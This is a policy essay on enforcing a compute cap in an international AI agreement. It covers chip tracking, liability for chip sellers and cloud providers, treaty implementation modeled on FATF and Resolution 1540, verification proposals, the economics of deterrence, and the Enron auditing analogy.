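In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that data centers can use to monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed then that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Bureau audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates location from data sent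 by the servers and from communication delays.

Nvidia has shown that it can locate chips whose owners cooperate. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, but a neocloud could leave it off some of its servers. Comparing the software's records with sales invoices would reveal the missing chips only if someone tracked serial numbers through every resale.

Rudometkin's reaction suggests that sellers won't strongly resist tracking if it speeds up approval. He told Martin that the company would promise to use it "if this can help us get approved over there." A regulator could use this incentive, for example by deciding applications faster when the buyer accepts location signals.

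### What a seller could answer for

If the distributor checked the front company properly, obtained a license and shipped the 1,200 servers, its responsibility after the sale should depend on what it can still find out and do.

| Stage after the sale | What the seller can find out | Reasonable basis for a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Whether the servers reached the approved site | Failing to confirm their arrival |
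| Normal operation | The chips' location, if the buyer accepts checks | Skipping a scheduled check |
| Resale or relocation | A failed check, or a new owner asking for support | Failing to investigate and report, or continuing to supply the buyer |
| Rental to other customers | What the buyer discloses | Supplying more chips after learning of a forbidden customer |
| A training run over the cap | Usually nothing | Continuing support after a regulator's warning |

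Making the seller pay for every chip that disappeared would be a mistake. The seller cannot prevent an honest buyer from going bankrupt or a thief from robbing a warehouse, so it would raise its prices to cover the cost, as in Hamdani's analysis of gatekeepers that cannot tell their customers apart.

A failed location check should prompt an inquiry but not count as proof of a violation. If Nvidia monitored a million chips and 1% failed to respond in a given week because of repairs or network faults, that would be 10,000 chips, slightly more than the 9,600 in the illegal cluster. Nvidia would easily notice if all 9,600 belonged to one buyer and stopped responding, but a smuggler who bought 100 chips from each of 96 companies could hide them among the ordinary failures. Sellers would have to follow up on chips that failed to respond for several weeks, perhaps with an inspection.

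If the inquiry showed that the front company had moved its servers, Nvidia and the server maker could still withhold repairs and spare parts and refuse new orders. US export rules already forbid a company to service a controlled item that it knows was exported illegally. Losing support might not stop a 90-day run, but it would make the chips worth less to a buyer that hoped to use them for years.

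The duty also has to fall on a company that can pay the penalty. If the distributor earned 5% on $288 million of accelerators, it would make about $14 million, and a civil penalty of twice the sale's value would probably bankrupt it. Nvidia has far more money and runs the tracking software. It would be sensible to make the distributor responsible for checking the buyer and Nvidia responsible for checking the chips' location, and to require both to report what they learned.

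Tracking software complicates the last row of the table. Fleet Intelligence monitors chips' performance as well as their location, and performance data might reveal that thousands of chips were working together on one job. If Nvidia received such data, it could no longer claim ignorance of a large training run. It would therefore have a reason to collect less data, much as early online services had a reason not to read their users' messages. A safe harbor for sellers that report what their monitoring reveals would weaken that incentive.

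Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to go further, with a bill requiring a license to operate advanced accelerators. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect. A seller that controlled those licenses could refuse to renew one in the middle of a run, and it would be fair to hold the seller liable, like a cloud provider, for ignoring a regulator's order to do so. Other countries might refuse to buy such chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any.

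## How an agreement between states becomes a duty on companies

An AI agreement would bind the states that sign it, not the companies in them. Suppose the front company from the earlier example rents its chips from a cloud provider in Virginia, and its owner breaks the cap. The provider has not broken any promise to China or any other party, and it has broken the law only if the United States has turned the agreement into a statute with penalties for providers.

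### From the treaty to the customer

A legislature normally has to pass a law to turn a treaty into a duty on companies. Courts in some countries can apply a treaty directly, but treaties rarely set the size of a company's fine or name the office that collects it. The law gives a regulator power over providers, and the providers check their customers.

| Who owes the duty | What they owe | Who checks | Who can punish, and how |
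|---|---|---|---|
| The state | A law enforcing the cap and a regulator able to apply it | Other parties' reviewers or inspectors | The other parties, through public criticism, trade restrictions or suspending their own promises |
| The regulator | Inspections and action on reports | Ministers, legislators and national auditors | The government, by replacing its leaders or changing its powers |
| The provider | Customer checks, usage records and reports of suspicion | The regulator | The regulator, through fines or loss of a license |
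| The customer | A truthful identity and use within the limits | The provider | The provider, by closing the account; courts, through fines or prison |

China could not fine the provider in Virginia. It could complain to Washington or stop observing the cap itself, but the American regulator would have to deal with the provider. Banking works in much the same way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks. The international body that sets standards for those checks has no power over a bank.

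Companies also report suspicions to the state. A bank sends its reports to its country's financial intelligence unit, which analyzes them and passes serious cases to investigators. Isle of Man GSC, the island's gambling regulator, describes this unit as central to detecting money laundering. The banking standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012) require banks to report suspicions and forbid them from telling the customer about the report, which is known as tipping off.

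Secrecy is harder to keep with compute, because shutting down a suspicious run alerts the customer and leaving it alone lets the training continue. The cluster in the example would reach the cap on about day 30. If the provider reported it on day 15, investigators could let it run for another week while they traced the owner and still stop it in time. The regulator should decide whether to wait, because the provider cannot see the rest of the investigation.

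### Peer review in banking

Without a treaty, FATF gets governments to supervise banks. Its recommendations set a standard, and it expects each country to meet that standard through measures suited to its own laws and financial system (FATF 2012).

Members then assess one another. FATF's *More about mutual evaluations* explains that experts from other countries spend about four months checking whether the required laws exist, then visit to see whether they work, which the country has to prove. The country can comment on the draft report, but it has no say in choosing the assessors and no vote when the members discuss the findings. FATF used to concentrate on the laws themselves, but now gives more weight to results because experience showed that having laws was not enough.

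Reviewers under an AI agreement could ask a regulator for a copy of the statute, its inspection records and a list of the penalties it has imposed. They could even place test orders through an invented front company.

Peer review is slow, however. An evaluation takes up to 18 months, and in its current round FATF aims to leave 5 to 11 years between evaluations of the same country (FATF, 2022). In five years, a developer could finish 20 runs of 90 days each. Peer review can show whether a regulator is competent, but the regulator and the providers still have to catch individual runs.

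FATF can publicly list countries with serious weaknesses. Its *grey list* (2026) covers those that have committed to fixing them by agreed dates. A separate high-risk list names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for closer customer checks on business with Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies. A listing can therefore change how a bank treats its customers.

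Governments work to get off FATF's grey list. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left it in October 2025 after completing their action plans (FATF, 2025). Algeria and Namibia followed in June 2026 after successful visits (FATF, 2026). In October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). These removals are good evidence that listing gets governments to change their rules and procedures, but weaker evidence that criminals launder less money. The continued listing of Iran and North Korea suggests that some governments will put up with the pressure.

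If an AI agreement had a similar list, chip sellers and cloud providers elsewhere could apply stricter checks to customers from a listed country. This would worry a country that imports its accelerators, such as Malaysia, much more than it would worry the United States, because American companies design most of the chips that other countries would be threatening to withhold.

### Resolution 1540

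FATF depends on countries' willingness to take part. The UN Security Council took a more forceful approach to weapons supplies in 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology was exposed. It adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every UN member.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires each state to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard related materials, control their export and transit, and penalize violations of the export rules. A company that makes specialized valves therefore answers to its own country's export office, not to the Security Council.

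A committee of the Council's members collects national reports on these laws and helps match states that need assistance with states that offer it. Nearly every UN member has sent at least one report. But a report that lists export laws does not show that customs officers apply them. The committee can visit a country only by invitation, and it cannot punish states or companies. Resolution 1540 has mainly given every state the same legal duty and a place to report on it, and has done less to show whether the controls work.

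A similar Security Council resolution for compute could require controls on cloud providers and chip sellers even in countries that had not signed the AI agreement. If it copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, it would not cover state projects. The United States and China can each veto it, so it could extend an agreement between them but not replace one.

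### When a company's act becomes the state's

If a private developer breaks the cap, its home state has not necessarily broken the agreement. The general rules for deciding this come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

A private company's conduct is normally its own. It counts as the state's if the company is exercising governmental powers that the law has given it, if it is acting on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. For example, if a ministry ordered a cloud provider to host an illegal run, hosting it would be the state's act. State ownership alone is not enough, so hosting the run might not be the state's act if a state-owned provider decided to do it for purely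 commercial reasons.

A state's control over a private group can be hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control over the operations in question. A government that gave a developer subsidies and cheap electricity could likewise argue that it did not control what the developer did.

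A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent a private act. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the same court held that Iran was at first responsible for failing to protect it. After Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, the occupation became Iran's own act.

The duty to prevent is usually one of due diligence, which means a state must make a serious effort but need not guarantee success. In 2011 an international tribunal's seabed chamber advised that a state sponsoring a deep-sea mining company must pass suitable laws and enforce them. It also advised that the state is not liable for damage the company causes if the state has taken all necessary and appropriate measures.

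On that standard, the United States would probably not be responsible for a front company that had deceived a careful provider and a competent regulator. It would probably be responsible if the provider had reported the cluster on day 15 and officials had not read the report until day 90. Reports can become evidence against the state that receives them, which gives a government a reason to want fewer. The agreement could counter this by making the lack of a working reporting system a breach in itself.

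The parties could choose a stricter rule. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its national activities in space even when a private company carries them out. If an AI agreement had a similar clause on training runs, other states would not have to prove that a government controlled the company or was careless, and every government would have a strong reason to supervise its providers. Some governments might refuse to sign because they could not be sure of catching every well-disguised customer.

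### What verification proposals ask of providers

Researchers disagree about how much an AI agreement should rely on providers, largely because they worry about different violators. Those concerned about violations by companies give providers a large role, while those concerned about violations by states treat a provider's records as claims that somebody else has to check.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of ideas for a treaty, repeats the reporting and access rules that Heim and colleagues and Egan and Heim proposed. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further in their plan for pausing large training runs. Governments or an international body would impose similar duties on providers, with penalties rising from fines to bans and criminal prosecution. They compare such advance checks to employers withholding tax before paying wages, with audits afterward to find evasion.

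Al Ramiah and colleagues also want an international registry to track each chip from the factory onward. They accept that the body running it might have no formal power over states. That body would warn national regulators and suppliers, who could then cut off a violator.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a government may itself cheat and spend billions of dollars doing so. Data-center operators would register their chips with a central regulator and keep records of what the chips were doing. States would declare their data centers, and international inspectors would look for a random sample of the chips. Inspectors could also have part of a recorded workload rerun in a data center that both sides trusted, to check whether the result matched.

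Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A 90-day run would then take about 25 years or more. They do not specify which institutions would carry out the verification.

Baker and colleagues call the party that has to show compliance the "prover", which could be a company or a government that controls the companies on its territory. The "verifier" could be a government body or a third party. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They want each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that a false declaration by the provider would not defeat the system. The six layers do not include a provider's checks on its customers.

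Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms and divides them similarly. Billing data, customer checks and account closures suit regulation within one country, with FATF as a model for aligning national rules. A treaty among many states would need tools such as inspections, chips that count their own operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Inspectors could start now, but the chip-based tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. Ansari therefore recommends starting with national rules and building the international system alongside them.

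Gatekeeper duties could be in place years before most of the treaty tools, which is a good reason to start with them. But they would mostly restrain private developers, and a rival government would have little reason to accept a provider's records without checking them.

### Who should receive the reports

If the front company's owner splits the 9,600 chips equally among providers in four countries, each provider supplies 2,400 chips and performs 7.5 × 10^24 operations over 90 days. Each provider stays below the cap, but the combined run is three times the permitted size.

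Each provider could report only to its own country's regulator, as banks do. The regulator can demand documents and order a shutdown, and trade secrets stay in the country. It can also investigate false alarms. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to fool it. If similar software wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 lawful customers, somebody would have to clear 50 of them. But none of the four regulators would see a run above the cap, and other parties would have to trust each regulator not to suppress a report about a favored company.

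Every report could go to **all parties to the agreement**. Suppressing a report would then be almost impossible, and any government could add up the four accounts. But Beijing would learn when an American developer was starting a large run, and Washington would learn the same about Chinese developers. Each additional recipient would also make a leak more likely. If an agreement had 20 parties, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking the reports in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. Rival states would be unlikely to share anything more detailed than annual totals this way.

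An international body with a small professional staff could combine reports from many countries without showing them to every government. But it would depend on states to act. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear safeguards, mainly refers apparent violations to states, primarily through the Security Council. An international AI body would probably have to ask a national regulator to stop a run, and some governments would suspect its staff of spying.

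A combination would work better. The provider could send its full report to the home regulator and, at the same time, a short notice to the international body giving the owner's identity, the number of chips and the operations performed so far. The regulator would then have ten days to tell the body what it had done. The regulator could still make a bad decision, but it could not credibly deny receiving the report.

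The threshold for these notices would have to be low. If providers reported only at half the cap, the four in the example would report on day 60, a month after the combined run had passed the cap. With a threshold of 10^24 operations, all four would report on day 12. If their notices listed the same owner, that would leave 18 days to stop the run before it passed the cap. Sending two reports would not help if a host state ordered its provider to falsify both.

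## Why gatekeepers deter small violators better than large ones

A duty in national law changes a provider's conduct only if breaking it would cost the provider more than turning the customer away. Breaking the duty usually costs more than losing a small customer, but it may not cost more than losing a very large one. The argument rests on the economics of accident law, the published finances of one AI company and some invented examples.

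### Fines larger than the violator can pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the penalty that would deter them. Someone with $30,000 loses everything whether the liability is $30,000 or $100,000, so raising the penalty above $30,000 has no further effect. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may spend too little on running it safely.

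Shavell was writing about accidents, and breaking a cap on training is deliberate, but the expected fine is calculated the same way. In an invented example, a small lab has $5 million in assets and expects to make $20 million from a training run that breaks the cap, with a 30% chance of detection. However large the fine, the lab's expected loss is at most $1.5 million (30% of $5 million). Even certain detection would cost it only $5 million.

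This assumes that the owners have moved the $20 million out of reach before the regulator arrives. If the regulator could seize that money too, the lab's expected loss would rise to $7.5 million. The run would still be worth it unless the chance of detection exceeded 80%.

Shavell reviewed several remedies. Prison can frighten an owner who has no money to lose, but it burdens society and works only if the police can reach the owner. Compulsory insurance would make the lab pay for the risk in advance, though few insurers would cover a deliberate violation. Liability can also be extended to someone who has a relationship with the wrongdoer, which Shavell expected to reduce risk to the extent that this other party has assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. A large cloud provider has assets at stake and has that control while the rental lasts.

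### What screening is worth to the provider

A lab with $5 million could hardly afford a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million on rented H100s. If the cap is instead 10^24 operations and the lab wants to run 2.4 × 10^24, the rent is about $3.3 million, and a provider that keeps 30% of it earns about $1 million.

The 30% chance of detection barely deters the lab, but the provider faces a $50 million penalty at the same odds. If the provider knew about the plan and served the lab anyway, it would take on $15 million in expected penalties to earn $1 million, so it would refuse.

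The provider usually does not know whether a customer is a violator. If it cannot check, it does best to refuse anyone whose chance of being one exceeds about 7%, which is the $1 million it earns from a customer divided by the $15 million expected penalty for serving a violator. If 5% of the customers who look like this lab are violators, the provider would serve them all and earn an average of $250,000 each, after subtracting $750,000 in expected penalties. A check that caught four in five violators would raise the average to $810,000, so it would be worth up to $560,000 per customer. The check assumed in earlier examples cost only $50,000.

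If 10% of these customers were violators, a provider that could not check them would refuse them all. With the check, it could serve those that passed and earn about $620,000 per applicant. Screening would then also benefit honest labs, because without it no provider with good reason to fear the penalty would rent to them.

More generally, a provider will refuse a customer that it knows to be a violator if

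d × min(F, A) > m + s × G

Here d is the chance of detection, F is the fine and A is the provider's assets, so min(F, A) is the most a regulator can collect. The provider's profit from the customer is m, the customer's gain from the violation is G, and the share of that gain that reaches the provider is s. In the example, s is zero, so the provider weighs an expected penalty of $15 million against a profit of $1 million. The lab keeps the whole gain, so it weighs an expected penalty of $1.5 million against a gain of $20 million. Gatekeeper liability works when the gatekeeper gains little from the violation and has much to lose.

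Some gatekeepers have little to lose. A reseller with $2 million in assets risks at most $600,000 in expected penalties, so it would knowingly serve the lab. The expected fine could exceed the profit only if the reseller had more than $3.3 million in assets. Violators would tend to gather at such companies, which may be the only ones willing to serve them.

An AI agreement could require every provider to hold a minimum amount of assets or carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may undesirably exclude parties with low assets. In the cloud market, the rules would protect the biggest companies from smaller competitors. Shavell had also pointed out in 1986 that insurance encourages care only when the insurer can observe how careful the insured party is. An insurer could easily confirm that a reseller has a procedure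 for checking customers, but would have more trouble telling whether the staff follow it.

Limited assets also affect the choice between strict liability and negligence. Shavell showed that a company with few assets has a stronger reason to take care under negligence, because care then removes its liability. Consider a reseller with $7 million in assets, again with 5% violators among its customers. The check costs it about $90,000 per customer ($50,000 for the work and $40,000 in lost profit from the violators it turns away). The check saves $84,000 in expected penalties under strict liability and $105,000 under negligence, so the reseller would make it only under negligence. Strict liability suits a provider that can pay, but a negligence rule may lead one that can't to take more care.

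### Customers worth more than the penalty

Now suppose the customer is a leading developer that expects to gain $20 billion from breaking the cap. The provider would earn $1 billion on the contract and, because it owns 10% of the developer, another $2 billion through its shares. A 30% chance of a $50 million penalty has an expected cost of only $15 million, against a $3 billion benefit. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to make refusal worthwhile. If the provider owned no shares, about $3.3 billion would be enough.

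A provider that owns no shares in a customer may still depend on it. A data-center operator often builds a site for an anchor tenant, a customer that takes most of the space and whose lease persuades banks to lend. If the operator refused that tenant, it could lose the whole site to its creditors. For such a company, m includes all the future business it expects from the customer.

Many of the companies that supply the leading developers also finance them. Microsoft, for example, has a stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's preparations for a stock-market listing have made unusual detail about other cases public. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US regulators on October 26, along with many of its financing contracts.

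According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that the contracts cap Amazon's stake at 12%. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private funding round, a 12% stake would be worth about $116 billion, so a 10% rise in Anthropic's value could bring Amazon up to $11.6 billion. Amazon would still share in such gains through its newer shares, although they carry no votes and so limit its say over Anthropic.

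Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price, and it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their customers through marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If they keep a commission on these sales, they earn more when the models improve, whether or not they own shares.

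Chip suppliers can also have a financial stake in their customers. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom, which leases chip equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary, will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt rather than paying in cash.

Unlike a shareholder, a lender owed a fixed sum gains little from a more valuable model. A ruinous fine on the borrower could leave the debt unpaid, so the lender would prefer the borrower to obey the cap. But once the borrower has broken it, the same risk gives the lender a reason to keep quiet.

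This doesn't show that Amazon, Google or Broadcom would tolerate a violation. They have reputations and other businesses to protect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, which gives them some reason to want a rival's illegal run stopped. But a regulator could rely on their financial interest in refusing to supply a violator only if it set very large penalties. Otherwise, it would have to make somebody without a stake in the developer do the checking.

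Large developers are easier to punish directly because they have assets. To deter the developer in the example, the fine would have to exceed about $67 billion ($20 billion divided by 30%), which a company worth several hundred billion dollars could pay. A fine that size would also reduce the value of the provider's 10% stake, and the expected loss would cancel the $2 billion gain. But a government would have to be willing to impose it, and $67 billion is about 50 times what the US Treasury took from TD Bank.

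If a developer owns its data centers, the chip seller is usually the only gatekeeper left, and the orders can be enormous. A million accelerators at $30,000 each cost $30 billion. Megaspeed, now under investigation, was one such large customer for Nvidia. A seller would lose little revenue by refusing a small lab, but refusing its biggest buyers would affect its share price.

### How a small lab gets past its suppliers

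Even a provider with every reason to refuse the small lab may never examine it. Suppose the lab splits its run among five providers. Each earns $200,000 and still faces the $50 million penalty, but the lab now looks like thousands of ordinary customers, of whom perhaps only one in 1,000 is a violator. The expected penalty is $15,000 per customer, so a provider will not spend $50,000 to check each one. Pooled reports or a cheap identity check on every customer would counter this.

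The lab can also look for another supplier. Liability deters a provider only if the law applies to it, so a single provider in a country outside the agreement could be enough to supply the lab.

The lab can instead use chips bought before the agreement began. Its run needs about 770 H100s for 90 days, and sellers can't take back chips they have already sold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold during the first two years of an agreement would make up 84% of all the compute sold by then. Controls on new sales would therefore soon cover most of what a leading developer needs, but they would do much less to stop a small lab that needs only a few hundred working old chips.

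### Falling compute needs

The small lab's position improves as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which was less than outsiders had generally assumed. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

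*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, and that the danger to an agreement depends on how much compute the most harmful abilities take. Nobody outside the companies knows how much that is.

The speed of the decline matters as much as the current level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then modeled a system's capability, C, as

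C = k log F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that developers had trained in the same way. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) each year, or about six.

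At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would take fewer than 10^25 about 15 months later. The table shows how the same model would come within a small lab's means. It assumes H100s running at 40% utilization and costing $2 an hour each. The last column uses a slower rate, about threefold a year, which Scher and Thiergart cite from earlier research.

| Date | Operations needed, falling sixfold a year | H100s for a 90-day run | Rent | Operations needed, falling threefold a year |
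|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 | 32,000 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| December 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $23 million | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| December 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | $3.9 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| December 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $640,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A cap of 10^25 would forbid this model in December 2026 and December 2027. By December 2028, at the sixfold rate, a developer could train it with about a quarter of the compute the cap allows, so suppliers would have no grounds under the cap to refuse the developer. The 890 chips needed then would still slightly exceed the American licensing threshold of about 760 H100s, but the 150 needed a year later would fall below it.

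A violator that needs fewer chips also has more possible suppliers. The roughly 5 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners would be enough on paper for about 155 clusters of 32,000 chips or about 5,600 clusters of 890. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would lower the 2028 rent to about $2.3 million, an amount the lab with $5 million could afford.

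A lab can save more by starting from a model someone else trained. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. The difference came from the later stages of training. If a cap counted only the operations in the new work, a lab that downloaded a capable model and improved it might stay well below the limit.

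The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. Ho and colleagues had suitable data from only three model families, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. They also assumed that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against that assumption. Earlier research had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. By removing the main innovations from small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. They attributed most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between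 model size and the amount of data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations but 4-fold in a run of 10^25.

If this is right, a lab limited to 10^24 operations gains less from new algorithms than a leading company does. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than those at issue here, so their results are weak evidence about the difference between 10^24 and 10^26. An agreement might also redirect research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute could lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

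States could lower the cap every year to keep up. At the sixfold rate, a cap of 10^25 would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years, and renting that much compute costs less than $400,000. Providers would then have to check many more customers, most of them honest, and $50,000 would be a large part of each bill.

The dispute over American safety rules is an early sign of how unpopular a low compute cap could be. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that the regulatory threshold for large developers' models be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that the higher figure could miss capable models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected that 10^25 is about 100 times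 below what leading models use and could burden smaller developers. Crossing that threshold would trigger safety rules, whereas an AI agreement's cap would forbid training runs above it.

McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Those measures would track the danger more closely than a count of operations. But regulators would have to get them from the developer, because a cloud provider's usage records do not include them.

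## What banks and auditors show about gatekeepers

The record of auditors and banks is the closest thing to a test of gatekeeper liability for cloud providers and chip vendors, but it is only an analogy because auditors and banks don't supply compute.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, reported revenue of $13.3 billion in 1996 and $100.8 billion in 2000, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. It booked the expected profits from long contracts at the start and moved debts into partnerships it treated as separate companies. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts. In November 2001 Enron conceded that some of the partnerships belonged in its own accounts. The correction erased nearly $600 million of reported profit, and Enron filed for bankruptcy within a month.

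On paper, Andersen was a strong gatekeeper. A company listed in the United States must publish audited accounts, so a refusal to sign would have been a crisis for Enron. Andersen's reputation was also worth far more than one client. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue.

Coffee argued in *Understanding Enron* (2002) that going along with a client's misbehavior became less risky and more profitable for gatekeepers during the 1990s. The risk fell partly because the law changed. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended private suits against those who merely aid a securities fraud, and in 1995 Congress made fraud suits harder to bring and generally limited an auditor to paying its own share of the losses. The profit rose because auditors sold more consulting to the companies they audited. Of the $52 million Enron paid its auditor, $27 million was for work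 other than the audit. Coffee told Multinational Monitor (2002) that auditors often saw the audit as a way to reach senior managers, who might buy more lucrative services.

This explanation fits the rise in the number of times American companies corrected their published earnings, from about 49 a year between 1990 and 1997 to 156 in 2000. But share prices boomed and executives received far more stock options in the same years, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise was due to auditors. *What Caused Enron?* (Coffee, 2004) criticized the popular alternative explanation, a decline in business morality, because its supporters inferred the decline from the scandals it was supposed to explain.

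Coffee told the interviewer that it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that brought in less than 1% of its revenue, yet Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's, even with consulting fees. One explanation is that a partner's interests can differ from the firm's, which Cunningham lists among the weaknesses of reputation as a restraint. Enron was a huge client for the partner in charge of its audit. When an Andersen specialist in accounting rules objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. A cloud provider runs a similar risk if the salesperson who earns a commission on a 9,600-chip order also decides whether the customer has passed the provider's checks.

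Andersen was punished severely for destroying documents, not for its audits. Its staff had shredded files as investigators closed in, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up auditing public companies that August, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

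### What inspectors find in audits

Congress responded to Enron by creating a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every year its inspectors review a selection of each large firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky. They publish the share of those audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the following rates for the six largest American firms.

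| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Many smaller firms do worse. The PCAOB put the 2024 rate at 39% for all the firms it inspected, and at 61% for firms that are outside the global networks and inspected only every three years. In 2025 it found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

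A client's accounts can be right even when the audit is deficient, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), the auditors' trade association, counts only one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits inspectors reviewed at the six firms. Most clients are honest, so an auditor that skimps on its work usually gets away with it, as would a cloud provider that skipped its ownership checks. A regulator therefore has to inspect the checks themselves rather than wait for a violation.

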